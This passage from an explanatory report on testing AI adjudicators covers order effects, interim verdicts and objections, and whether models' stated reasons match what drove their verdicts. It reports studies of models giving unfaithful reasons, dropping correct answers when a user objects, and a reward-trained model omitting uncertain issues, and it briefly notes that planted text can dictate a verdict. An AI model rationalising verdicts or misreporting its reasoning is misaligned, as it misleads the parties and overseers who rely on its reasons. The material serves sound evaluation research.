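Suppose a model orders payment if the builder's submission is convincing, wherever that submission appears, and ignores the homeowner's. Swapping the submissions never changes its verdict, so it gets perfect scores for repetition stability (1), position consistency (1) and preference fairness (0). A model that always finds for the claimant gets the same scores, as does one that always declares a tie, if the prompt allows ties.

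Ablation in both orders can detect such a model. In version 2 of the builder's case, deleting the settlement defence (D2) should greatly raise p(pay) in both orders. If p(pay) stays low in both orders after the deletion, the model may have some other reason to find for the homeowner. If p(pay) is high in both orders with or without D2, the model has disregarded a complete defence, even though it is perfectly consistent. If deleting D2 raises p(pay) only when the homeowner comes second, the model takes the settlement into account only in that order.

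## Asking for a judgment before the second side is heard

In an order test, the model reads both submissions before deciding anything, but many systems require a judgment earlier. A court's software might score the builder's claim on the day it arrives, weeks before the homeowner answers, and then pass the score along with the file. A tester can measure whether an early judgment changes the final one.

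### The procedure

1. Send the model the shared facts and the builder's submission in one message and the homeowner's submission in the next. Ask who should win only at the end.
2. Send the same messages in a new conversation, but also ask who should win after the first one. Leave the model's answer in the conversation.
3. Repeat both versions with the homeowner's submission first.
4. As a control, replace the early question with a neutral one, such as when the builder finished the work.

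For each order, the tester then calculates:

effect of the interim judgment = final p(pay) with an interim judgment − final p(pay) without one

Comparing the two orders shows what kind of effect it is:

- If the interim judgment helps whichever party came first, the model is sticking to its early answer.
- If it helps whichever party came second, the model is overreacting to the latest submission.
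- If it helps the same party in both orders, the extra question has made the model more favourable to that party in general.

The neutral question shows whether the effect comes from judging early or just from answering twice.

### Six Polish criminal cases

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on people that was later repeated on models. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people without legal training. Participants read summaries of six real Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In three cases they rated guilt only at the end, and in the other three they also rated it after the first half. The researchers varied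 which half came first.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 English translations of the same summaries. Each trial was a separate conversation about one case. The software chose the case, the order and the number of ratings at random, and the model had to answer with only a number. Each model completed 720 trials for each set of instructions, about as many as the 715 final ratings from people. The table gives the average final rating under the basic instructions.

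| | Incriminating half first, one rating | Incriminating half first, two ratings | Exonerating half first, one rating | Exonerating half first, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating half came last. With a single rating, the order changed the result by 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. With an interim rating, the differences grew to 1.77, 1.80 and 0.60. The increase was statistically significant in all three groups, so asking for an early judgment made the final one depend more on the order.

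The interim rating pushed people's final ratings towards whichever half came last. Their guilt ratings fell by 0.54 points when the exonerating half came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating half did. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. GPT-4o's final ratings instead rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points, so the extra question alone made it rate the defendant guiltier. GPT-5.2's ratings rose by 0.33 points when the incriminating half came last and barely changed when the exonerating half did. These averages are rough, because some cases received much higher ratings than others and the mix of cases varied slightly between conditions. The significance tests adjust for this.

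Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may be anchoring on their own earlier answers. That could explain why GPT-4o's ratings rose when the incriminating half came first, since a high interim rating would pull the final one up. Anchoring is a poor explanation for the results when the exonerating half came first. People gave low interim ratings after reading only that half. If GPT-4o did the same, anchoring should have lowered its final rating, but it rose by 1.27 points. Bessis and colleagues propose asking the neutral question to narrow down the cause, but they did not try it.

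Neither experiment measured verdicts. A shift from 4.77 to 6.04 might turn an acquittal into a conviction, or both ratings might fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The halves were also summaries of evidence, whereas the builder and the homeowner answer each other's arguments. The large difference between GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, suggests that the results may not hold for newer models.

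### Whether legal training protects people

The order also affected judges, changing their average rating by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for people without legal training, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for defence lawyers. Neither the order effect nor the Evaluation Bias differed significantly between the groups. But with only 18 prosecutors and 22 defence lawyers, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

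The participants worked from paper booklets, probably at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with psychology students under supervision and found both effects again. When the students judged lightly disguised versions of the cases three weeks later, only the order effect reappeared. Many of them recognised the cases, which may explain why the other effect did not reappear.

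People sometimes favour the side they hear first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A tester therefore can't assume which side an early judgment will help.

### Instructions made little difference

Bessis and colleagues also tried three other sets of instructions. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

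For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, from about 1.5. The other two instructions had no reliable effect on it, and none of the three changed the effect of the interim rating. For GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled the order effect, adding 0.39 points. It also increased the effect of the interim rating by 0.23 points, and the legal expert instruction increased that effect by 0.16 points.

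The models were told to think carefully but had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning. The results therefore do not show that reasoning is useless. Bessis and colleagues left out written reasoning because it would have added intermediate steps, which were what the experiment was studying.

### When the second side arrives as an objection

If a model has already found for the builder, the homeowner's submission reads like an objection to its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied how models respond to objections. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models disagreed. They then presented the other model's answer in different ways and recorded how often the first model switched to it. In one version, the first model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate.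 In the others, a user replied to the model's answer with the competing one.

One answer in each pair was correct, so every switch was either an improvement or a mistake. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| How the other answer was presented | Switched overall | Switched when its own answer was correct | Switched when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 44% | 31% | 56% |
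| As a user's reply, with full reasoning | 56% | 45% | 66% |
| As a user's reply, formally worded, without reasoning | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| As a user's reply: "The answer should be C" | 85% | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the same reasoning more often from a user than in a side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B switched 86% of the time when a user objected and 57% of the time in the comparison. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 38% and 46%.

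*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) seems to show the opposite. Models that received advice changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when it was hidden. But the two studies compare different things, since a model is less willing to change its answer when it can see it and more willing when a user objects. Both effects can occur together in an interim-judgment test, so the model may become more or less willing to change its answer.

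### Why giving in is not the same as weighing

A model that orders payment after reading the builder's submission, then reverses its decision after reading the homeowner's, may be responding to the homeowner's argument or just agreeing with whichever side it read last. A model that weighs objections should accept good ones and reject bad ones, so whether it reverses its decision for the right objections matters more than how often it does so.

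In the last two rows of Kim and Khashabi's table, the casual and formal replies both gave the model a different answer without reasons, yet the casual one succeeded 85% of the time and the formal one 24%. The casual reply also made models abandon 76% of their correct answers. Part of the gap may come from the request in the formal reply to consider the earlier analysis, or from models treating a user's flat statement as an instruction, neither of which involves assessing an argument.

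The best measure here is how much more often a model gives up a wrong answer than a correct one. The difference was 25 percentage points for the side-by-side presentation, 21 when a user gave full reasoning, and 17 when a user replied casually. The presentation that changed the most answers was therefore among the worst at getting models to give up wrong answers rather than correct ones.

The models gave some weight to the quality of the reasoning. Kim and Khashabi had another model score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements, on a 25-point scale. On average, an objection's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the original's when the objection succeeded and 2.58 points lower when it failed. Multiple-choice questions also differ from disputes, where a party's submission need not come from the user.

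For the builder's case, the tester can let the model find for the builder on the first submission and then continue the conversation in three separate ways: with the genuine settlement defence (D2), with a settlement that plainly concerns another house, and with only a statement that the homeowner should win. A model that weighs the defence should change its verdict only for the first, whereas one that changes it for all three is giving in to any objection. The tester should also label each submission as a party's document so that the model does not treat it as a correction from its user.

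### The claim that 80% of jurors decide early

Trial lawyers often cite *The American Jury*, a 1966 book by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, for a finding it does not contain: that 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, before they have heard any evidence.

Crump (2026), in *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw*, quotes an advocacy manual that gives the figure as 30% to 75%. The law review's editors added a note calling the attribution a fabrication. They cite a 1987 article in which Zeisel wrote that "we never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question". Zeisel thought lawyers had confused the claim with the book's finding that the first vote in the jury room, which jurors cast after hearing all the evidence, almost always predicts the verdict. The law firm Steptoe's *Opening Statements in Complex Business Litigation* traces the 80% figure to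 studies from 1959 and 1966 that later writers took out of context.

Surveys of real jurors suggest a much lower number. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in serious criminal trials in four American cities. Only 9% said they had started leaning towards one side during the opening statements, compared with 53% during the evidence and 20% during deliberations. Leaning is also weaker than deciding, and in an earlier survey of civil jurors in Arizona, which Waters and Hans describe, 46% said they made up their minds during deliberations. Jurors in both surveys were recalling their views after the trial, so the figures are approximate.

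Early impressions can still influence how people interpret what comes later. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) reviews research suggesting that an opening statement gives jurors a framework for organising and remembering the evidence. In an experiment by Carlson and Russo, students read a mock case and noted as they read which side each item supported and which verdict they favoured. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that 75% of them distorted the evidence to some degree before reaching a decision. But asking for a running verdict may have strengthened the effect.

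### Designing the process

Leaving out the interim verdict is the best tested choice. In the Polish cases, this reduced the order effect by about half for people, a third for GPT-4o and three fifths for GPT-5.2, but did not remove it. Neither study measured whether the final ratings became more accurate.

Before the model forms a view, a system can have it summarise each side in a separate conversation, without asking who should win. None of these experiments tested this with two parties to a dispute. The closest evidence suggests that deciding from the summaries alone may make judgments worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), two models first recorded the evidence for comparing two texts, then chose between the texts using only that record. Their choices agreed less with human preferences and depended more on the order of the texts. This decline did not occur when the models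 listed the evidence and decided in a single step.

The procedure changed several things at once, so the study does not show which change was harmful. Losing the original texts is a plausible cause, though. If the summary leaves out the homeowner's signed settlement, a model that sees only the summary cannot recover it. The final prompt should therefore include both submissions in full, even if it also includes summaries.

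If a system needs an early score, such as one for deciding which claims are urgent, it can make the final decision in a new conversation that contains both submissions but not the score. A model without stored memory cannot access the earlier conversation, so the score cannot influence its final decision. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new conversation to correct a model's answer, and their side-by-side results support this, but none of these studies tested the approach on a legal dispute after an interim verdict.

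The fresh run does not remove the early score's influence on a human who has seen it. If an official reviews the model's final decision, the system should hide the score from the official as well.

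## Checking the stated reasons against what moved the verdict

The tests so far only change the file and record the verdict, so they would work on a model that gives no reasons. But when a model does give written reasons, the losing party will read them as an account of why it lost. A tester can check whether the reasons address every argument that needs an answer, and then whether the verdict depends on those reasons.

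### The coverage check

The tester takes the annotators' list, finds the passage of the decision that deals with each argument, and grades it as absent, mentioned, or answered with a reason. Suppose a model orders the homeowner to pay and writes:

"The homeowner pleads that the claim is out of time, but the 2021 email acknowledged the debt and restarted the six years. The homeowner also relies on a settlement signed in 2019. The builder finished the work and is entitled to the price."

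| Argument | Grade | Needs an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| D1: the claim is out of time | Answered with a reason | Yes |
| D2: the 2019 settlement ended the claim | Mentioned | Yes |
| D3: payment would be a hardship | Absent | No |

The decision fails because of D2. Leaving out D3 costs it nothing.

Graders need a rule for when a paraphrase counts as a mention. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) includes a grading prompt for summaries of court opinions, under which different wording counts if the core meaning is clear, but a statement that is vague or changes the legal meaning does not. Under that rule, "the homeowner points to earlier negotiations" would not count as mentioning a signed settlement.

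A model can do the grading, but it may be too lenient. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) made checklists from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. Each checklist arranges the parties' arguments as a tree, with smaller issues under the larger ones they help to decide, and includes the court's conclusion on every issue. Two groups of lawyers used the checklists to grade models' reasoning on 44 cases. Agreement between the two groups was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The GPT and Gemini graders' agreement with the lawyers was only 0.62 to 0.74. An analysis of errors by one of these graders, Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed that it often accepted a similar legal concept as the right one but rarely missed an answer that the lawyers had found. A lawyer should therefore recheck the passages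 that a model grades as answered.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small model using its checklist score as the reward. The model reached the right result more often but covered fewer issues. They suggest that it learned to leave out uncertain issues, since a wrong conclusion on a small issue tends to cause a wrong conclusion on the larger issue that depends on it. An adjudicator trained this way could become more accurate while giving the losing party fewer answers.

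Models often give incomplete reasons even when their verdict is right. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on applying written rules to cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. In one example, a model correctly rejected an insurance claim but cited a missed deadline, which a valid waiver had excused. The claim should have been rejected because the policy did not cover the loss.

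Zhao and colleagues' standard is stricter than the law's. They mark a response as incomplete if it omits any required condition, even when a shorter argument settles the case. A decision for the homeowner on D1 alone could fail their check for leaving out D2, although courts allow that omission. Automatic graders also had trouble spotting such omissions. Given one complete and one incomplete set of reasons for correct answers, the best of eighteen existing graders rated the complete one higher only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

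### Full marks for a rationalisation

Suppose a model always rules for whichever side comes last. On version 1 of the file, where the builder comes last, it orders payment and gives a sound reason for rejecting each of the homeowner's three arguments. All three reasons get the top grade, and the verdict is correct.

The tester then changes only the order of the submissions, putting the homeowner's last. The model now finds that the claim is out of time, and writes that the email was too vague to acknowledge the debt because it never mentioned $18,000. This reason answers the builder's only reply on limitation, so the new decision also gets full marks.

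A coverage check also misses any influence that nobody listed. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the federal judges responded to the defendant's character but never mentioned it in their reasons.

### Earlier research on unfaithful reasoning

Researchers call stated reasons faithful to the extent that they reflect what produced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises the main earlier findings. Turpin et al. (2023) showed that models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt but left them out of their chains of thought. Lanham et al. (2023) introduced ways to measure faithfulness, such as checking what answer a model would give partway through its reasoning. Chen et al. (2025) found that newer reasoning models also seldom disclosed the hints that had influenced them.

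Tapwal and colleagues applied the idea to LLM judges that compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. The researchers kept the texts fixed and either hid the source labels, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. They measured how much the verdicts changed, and how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They report substantial rationalisation in response to the labels.

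In the builder's case, a tester could mark the homeowner's submission as the work of a senior barrister in one file and of a trainee in another. If the homeowner loses both times, but the model calls the settlement argument "carefully developed" in one decision and "thin" in the other, the label has influenced the reasons. The tester also needs to rerun an identical file as a baseline.

### Making the stated reason false

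To test whether a stated reason matters, the tester makes it false and has the model decide again. Suppose the model finds for the builder on version 1 and calls the 2021 email decisive. The tester edits the email so that the homeowner denies owing anything, updates every passage that relies on it, and runs the new file in a fresh conversation. If the model still orders payment, the verdict did not depend on the reason the model gave. The tester chooses what to change based on the model's explanation, whereas in plain ablation the annotators choose what to remove.

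The tester should also change a fact that the model called unimportant. If the model dismissed the homeowner's hardship plea, for example, editing the case to give the homeowner a well-paid job should not change the verdict. Without this control, the tester could mistake a verdict that flips after any edit for evidence that the stated reasons are faithful.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) ran the test on medical decisions. Its systems read a patient's record and the entry criteria of a clinical trial, then decided whether the patient was eligible. One rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea and called his age decisive, because the criteria did not mention children.

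For each rejection, the researchers extracted the stated reasons, and a language model edited the patient's record just enough that those reasons no longer applied. Another model discarded edits that failed to do this, created a new obstacle or made no clinical sense. The system that had rejected the patient then decided the edited case. If its stated reasons were complete and had produced the rejection, it should now have accepted the patient. The table shows how often it did, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model.

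| How the system decided | Rejections that became acceptances |
|---|---|
| Wrote an analysis of every criterion, then decided | 65.0% |
| Labelled each criterion, after which a fixed rule decided (TrialGPT) | 61.1% |
| Reasoned and decided in one prompt, with a request to list every change needed for acceptance | 57.7% |
| Reasoned and decided in one prompt | 48.9% |
| Marked each criterion as met or not, then decided (ZSPM) | 26.6% |

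A clinician checked a sample of the edits that had passed automatic screening and found about 80% of them valid. If that figure held for the best system, its true flip rate would be between about 56%, if all the invalid edits were among the cases that flipped, and 81%, if they were all among the cases that did not. Even at 81%, about one in five rejections would remain after the stated reasons for them were removed.

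Another innocent explanation is that a patient may fail two criteria and the system may honestly report only one. But when the researchers asked for every change that acceptance would require, the rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Incomplete lists therefore seem to explain only part of the problem, unless the models could not list every change even when asked.

ZSPM's low rate may stem more specifically from how it handles missing information. In one example from the main accuracy tests, it marked six criteria as unmet only because the record did not mention them. For the faithfulness test, the researchers told it to label such criteria separately, and they edited only the obstacles that the record supported. If missing information still influenced its decisions, fixing the other obstacles would not have been enough to change them.

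The researchers tested only rejections. In a dispute, a tester should check verdicts in favor of each party, since a model's stated reasons may be faithful when it orders payment but not when it refuses.

In a variant, the model is told to write the edit itself: "Change as little of this file as possible so that the homeowner would win." *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the model must decide the edited case in a new conversation, because seeing its earlier answer could bias it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the edit is and whether it changes the evidence people consider relevant. Size matters because a model could always reverse the verdict by rewriting the whole dispute, which would reveal nothing about its reasons.

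A reason can pass all of these checks and still be bad. If a model says that it refused payment because of the homeowner's hardship, and orders payment once the hardship is gone, its explanation is faithful even though the decision is legally wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a small classifier that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used two automatic methods to pick out the passages behind each prediction. The passages scored well on faithfulness, which meant that the prediction held up when the classifier saw only those passages and weakened when they were missing. But in a comparison covering only ten cases, the passages differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give.

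### Swapping the legal authority

Lawyers often treat a citation as the strongest sign that a decision rests on law. *Cited but Not Consulted* tested whether the verdicts of seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) depended on the legal authority they named. When prompted to name the authority they relied on, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers.

The researchers then kept the facts and changed the legal authority. In an illustrative case, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The question in one prompt is whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in the other whether it violates Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model should be able to find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

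The four datasets used different kinds of authority:

| Dataset | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions | The Convention article, or the area of law the model was asked about | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| US court decisions with the holding removed | The name of the cited precedent | 0% to 21.7% |

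A low figure in this table does not prove that a model ignored the authority, because the right answer may be "no violation" under both articles. The researchers therefore also tested cases where the right answers differ, so a model answering correctly would always change its verdict. In two more controls, they either reworded the question without changing its meaning or replaced the authority with an invented one that had no legal standing. The next table gives the results for the human rights cases.

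| Model | Authority swapped | Question reworded | Invented authority | Authority swapped, right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 14% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 14% | 52% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 23% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% | 17% | 10% | 43% |

For every model, swapping the authority changed more verdicts than rewording the question, so the models responded to more than wording. But for both Qwen models, an invented authority changed more verdicts than a real one, which is hard to explain if they were applying the law named in the prompt. In cases where the right answers differed, even the most responsive model changed its verdict only about half the time.

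Mistakes account for some of that shortfall, because a wrong answer to either question can leave the two verdicts the same. Qwen3-8B was right 89% of the time in the main human rights sample. If it were equally accurate on both questions and its errors were independent, its verdict should change in about 80% of the cases where the right answers differ. It changed in 48%, so mistakes alone probably don't explain the shortfall. The contract results are weaker evidence, because a model that is right 77% of the time should change about 64% of its verdicts, and four of the six models tested on contracts changed 67%.

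The paper acknowledges a more basic problem, that changing the authority also changes the question. A model that finds no violation of either article may have considered each one properly and reached the same answer twice. The test on precedents avoids this problem because it changed only the case name, to "Doe v. Roe", and kept the surrounding text and the possible answers. But the surrounding text may be enough to identify the right holding, in which case a good lawyer would not need the name either.

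The samples were also small. Each comparison used 30 cases per model, and only 10 to 12 of the contract cases had different right answers. For Qwen3-14B, the 95% confidence interval around the 31% in the table runs from 14% to 48%, so the data can't support a ranking of the models. But the gap between naming an authority and depending on it appeared in every dataset, and it persisted in both the 70-billion-parameter model and one trained for legal reasoning.

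Text planted in a filing can also dictate a verdict, whatever authority the model goes on to cite.

### Inferring the reason from many decisions

A tester can also work out what usually drives a model's choices and compare that with what the model reports. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, each run with more and with less reasoning, choose from pairs of invented drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model picked one option and named the attribute that mattered most.

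Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.9 for safety, b₀ is zero, and the options are equal on everything else. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, efficacy adds 1.2 and safety subtracts 1.8. The total of −0.6 gives A a 35% chance of being chosen, so the formula predicts B, with safety as the main reason.

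On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute the models named matched the formula's main reason only 61.0% of the time. That is weak agreement, because the chosen option often had only one or two advantages. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of them at random would match about half the time. However, some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When one attribute clearly dominated, the disagreement fell to 11%.

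The formula only describes a pattern in the models' past choices, so Freedman and Toni tested it directly. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, they removed each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated reason. The models' past choices were therefore a better guide to what affected their decisions than their stated reasons were.

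For the builder's dispute, a tester could generate several hundred files that vary the date of the email, the scope of the settlement and the homeowner's finances, then fit a similar formula to the verdicts. The formula would need an extra term for files that contain both D1 and D2, because a simple sum cannot represent a verdict that either one alone would produce.

### Verdicts calculated from scored arguments

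Some systems avoid the gap between reasons and verdict by calculating the verdict from the reasons. *MArgE* (2025) describes the usual design. A language model generates arguments for and against a claim and arranges them in a tree, where each one supports or attacks another. A model then gives every argument a starting score. A fixed formula works up the tree, adjusting each argument's score based on the arguments that support or attack it, to reach a final score for the claim. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), cut-offs turn that final score into "true", "false" or "uncertain".

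With such a system, anyone can check whether the settlement argument contributed to the verdict by deleting its score and recalculating. The losing party can also challenge a particular number, which is easier than challenging a page of prose.

The result is only as good as the formula, however. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) calculates a margin by adding the final strengths of the arguments on one side and subtracting those on the other. Suppose a system used that margin for the builder's case, with these invented final strengths:

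| | Limitation | Settlement | Hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0.9 (B1) | 0.5 (B2) | – | 1.4 |
| Homeowner | 0.3 (D1) | 0.8 (D2) | 0.1 (D3) | 1.2 |

The builder wins by 0.2, but the homeowner should win, because the settlement defence is stronger than the reply to it and defeats the claim on its own. Hardship should not have a score. A better formula would compare each defence only with its own reply, and would order payment only if both defences failed.

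The starting scores are a bigger problem. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* leaves them to an assessor, and in the original version of the design that *MArgE* describes, the model scores its own arguments. A model that is already biased towards the homeowner, perhaps because of the order of the submissions, can give D2 a score of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The formula then carries that bias into the verdict, even though every step after the scoring is transparent. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* suggests using a separate model to score the arguments, so that no model scores its own, but the second model's biases can still affect the scores.

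Freedman and Toni tried a simple version of the design. In a fresh conversation, they asked the same models to score how decisive each attribute was, then added up the scores for each option. These choices were more consistent across reruns and rearranged prompts, agreeing 84% of the time, compared with 73% for direct answers. But the highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred reason for the models' ordinary choices 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the models named directly.

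VERDICT, the system proposed in the clinical-trial study, uses logic instead of scores. Language models translate the entry criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a program called a solver derives the decision from them. The solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Within the translated case, changing those facts provably reverses the decision. The design did not reduce accuracy, since VERDICT outperformed every system the researchers compared it with on both of their datasets.

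The proof does not cover the translation. On one set of 363 cases, VERDICT disagreed with the official answers 59 times. The researchers traced 10 of those disagreements to misreading the criteria and 31 to how VERDICT filled in information missing from the record. Translation would be harder in a legal version, because the dispute is often about a question such as whether an email "acknowledges" a debt, and the solver can only work with the language model's answer to it.

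TrialGPT's result shows that much can still go wrong before a fixed rule applies. In the researchers' set-up, the rule rejected a patient only if the model had labelled at least one criterion as failed. Editing the patient's record to remove the stated failures should therefore have led to acceptance, but 39% of the rejections stood. Bad edits may explain some of these. In the rest, the model must have labelled a criterion as failed in the edited record, though the edit was meant to remove all failures.

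A tester should therefore apply the earlier tests to the scores or labels as well as to the verdict. For example, the tester could check whether D2's score changes when the submissions swap places.

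## Looking for a verdict that came before the reasons

A tester who runs the model on their own machines can look inside it for a verdict it has not yet written. As the model processes text, each of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The tester can use a probe, which is a simple classifier, to try to predict the coming verdict from these activations.

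### What an early verdict would mean

Suppose the model reads the builder's submission, then the homeowner's, and then writes its reasons.

If a probe can read the verdict at the end of the builder's submission, the homeowner's case played no part in forming it, because activations depend only on the text up to that point. Only a verdict this early can show that the model did not consider one side, and the tester still has to check whether the homeowner's submission changed it.

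If the verdict becomes readable after both submissions but before any reasons, the model may still have weighed the two sides properly, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the reasons are a rationalisation.

If the probe can detect the verdict only once the model has started writing its reasoning, that reasoning probably helped produce the verdict, unless the probe was too weak to detect it earlier.

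Most published research checks whether the model already has an answer after it has read the whole question and before it writes its reasons. This helps show whether the reasons produced the answer, but not whether the model considered both sides.

### Training a probe

The researchers behind *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* trained probes on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For each model and task, the method was:

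1. Let the model reason its way through 500 questions and sort them by its final answer.
2. Record the activations at the closing colon, the last token before the reasoning starts.
3. Average the activations over the questions that ended in "yes", and separately over those that ended in "no".
4. Subtract one average from the other:

   w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

5. Take 500 new questions and score each by how closely its activations at the colon point in the direction of w.

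The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random question it went on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks cases, so a probe with a high AUC may still give poor probabilities for any single case.

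The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The last column of the table shows how much writing out the reasoning improved accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
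| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best layer for each combination. They suggest that scores on logical deduction are low because the models work out those answers while writing. The sports questions fit this explanation less well. Reasoning helped almost as much there as on logical deduction, yet the average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75.

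A model that has an answer before it starts writing may still change it when the text supports a different one. In 18 of the 20 combinations, replacing the model's reasoning with three dots changed no more than 20% of answers. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms, although the probes for that task were almost perfect.

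### Steering the answer

A probe might pick up something that accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, the researchers changed the activations along the probe's direction as the model wrote:

new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly, pushed it towards the wrong answer with increasing strength, and counted how often its answer flipped.

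Any large disturbance might make a model guess, which would flip about half of all yes-or-no answers. The researchers therefore tested pushes of the same length in random directions at right angles to w. These flipped answers at rates that levelled off near 50%, but pushing along w was more effective for every model and task. The difference was clearest for the two largest models, which resisted random pushes better.

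The steered models often wrote reasons for their new answers. One wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and based its wrong answer on that. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. The researchers call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. In the builder's case, inventing a signature on the 2021 email would be confabulation, and finding that the settlement covers the extension but ordering payment anyway would be non-entailment.

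A grading model classified a random sample of 200 answers that steering had made wrong. It found 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments, and 108 answers with both faults. Answers with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so damaged reasoning probably caused some of the wrong answers. It is a weaker explanation for the 47 confabulations, because their justifications were coherent.

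The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from making the word "yes" more likely at the end. Steering barely changed the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, the one model they tested that had been trained to reason at length. Its early activations also predicted its answers less well than other models' did, except on the anachronism questions, so its answers may depend more on what it writes before answering.

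*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that a probe can read some information from a model, that changing the information changes the verdict, and that the model actually used the information to reach its verdict. Its tests on LLM judges established the first two but not the third. Steering has the same limit. If pushing along w makes a model find for the builder, w can influence the verdict, but something else may have determined the verdict the model reached without steering.

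### Deciding whether to use a tool

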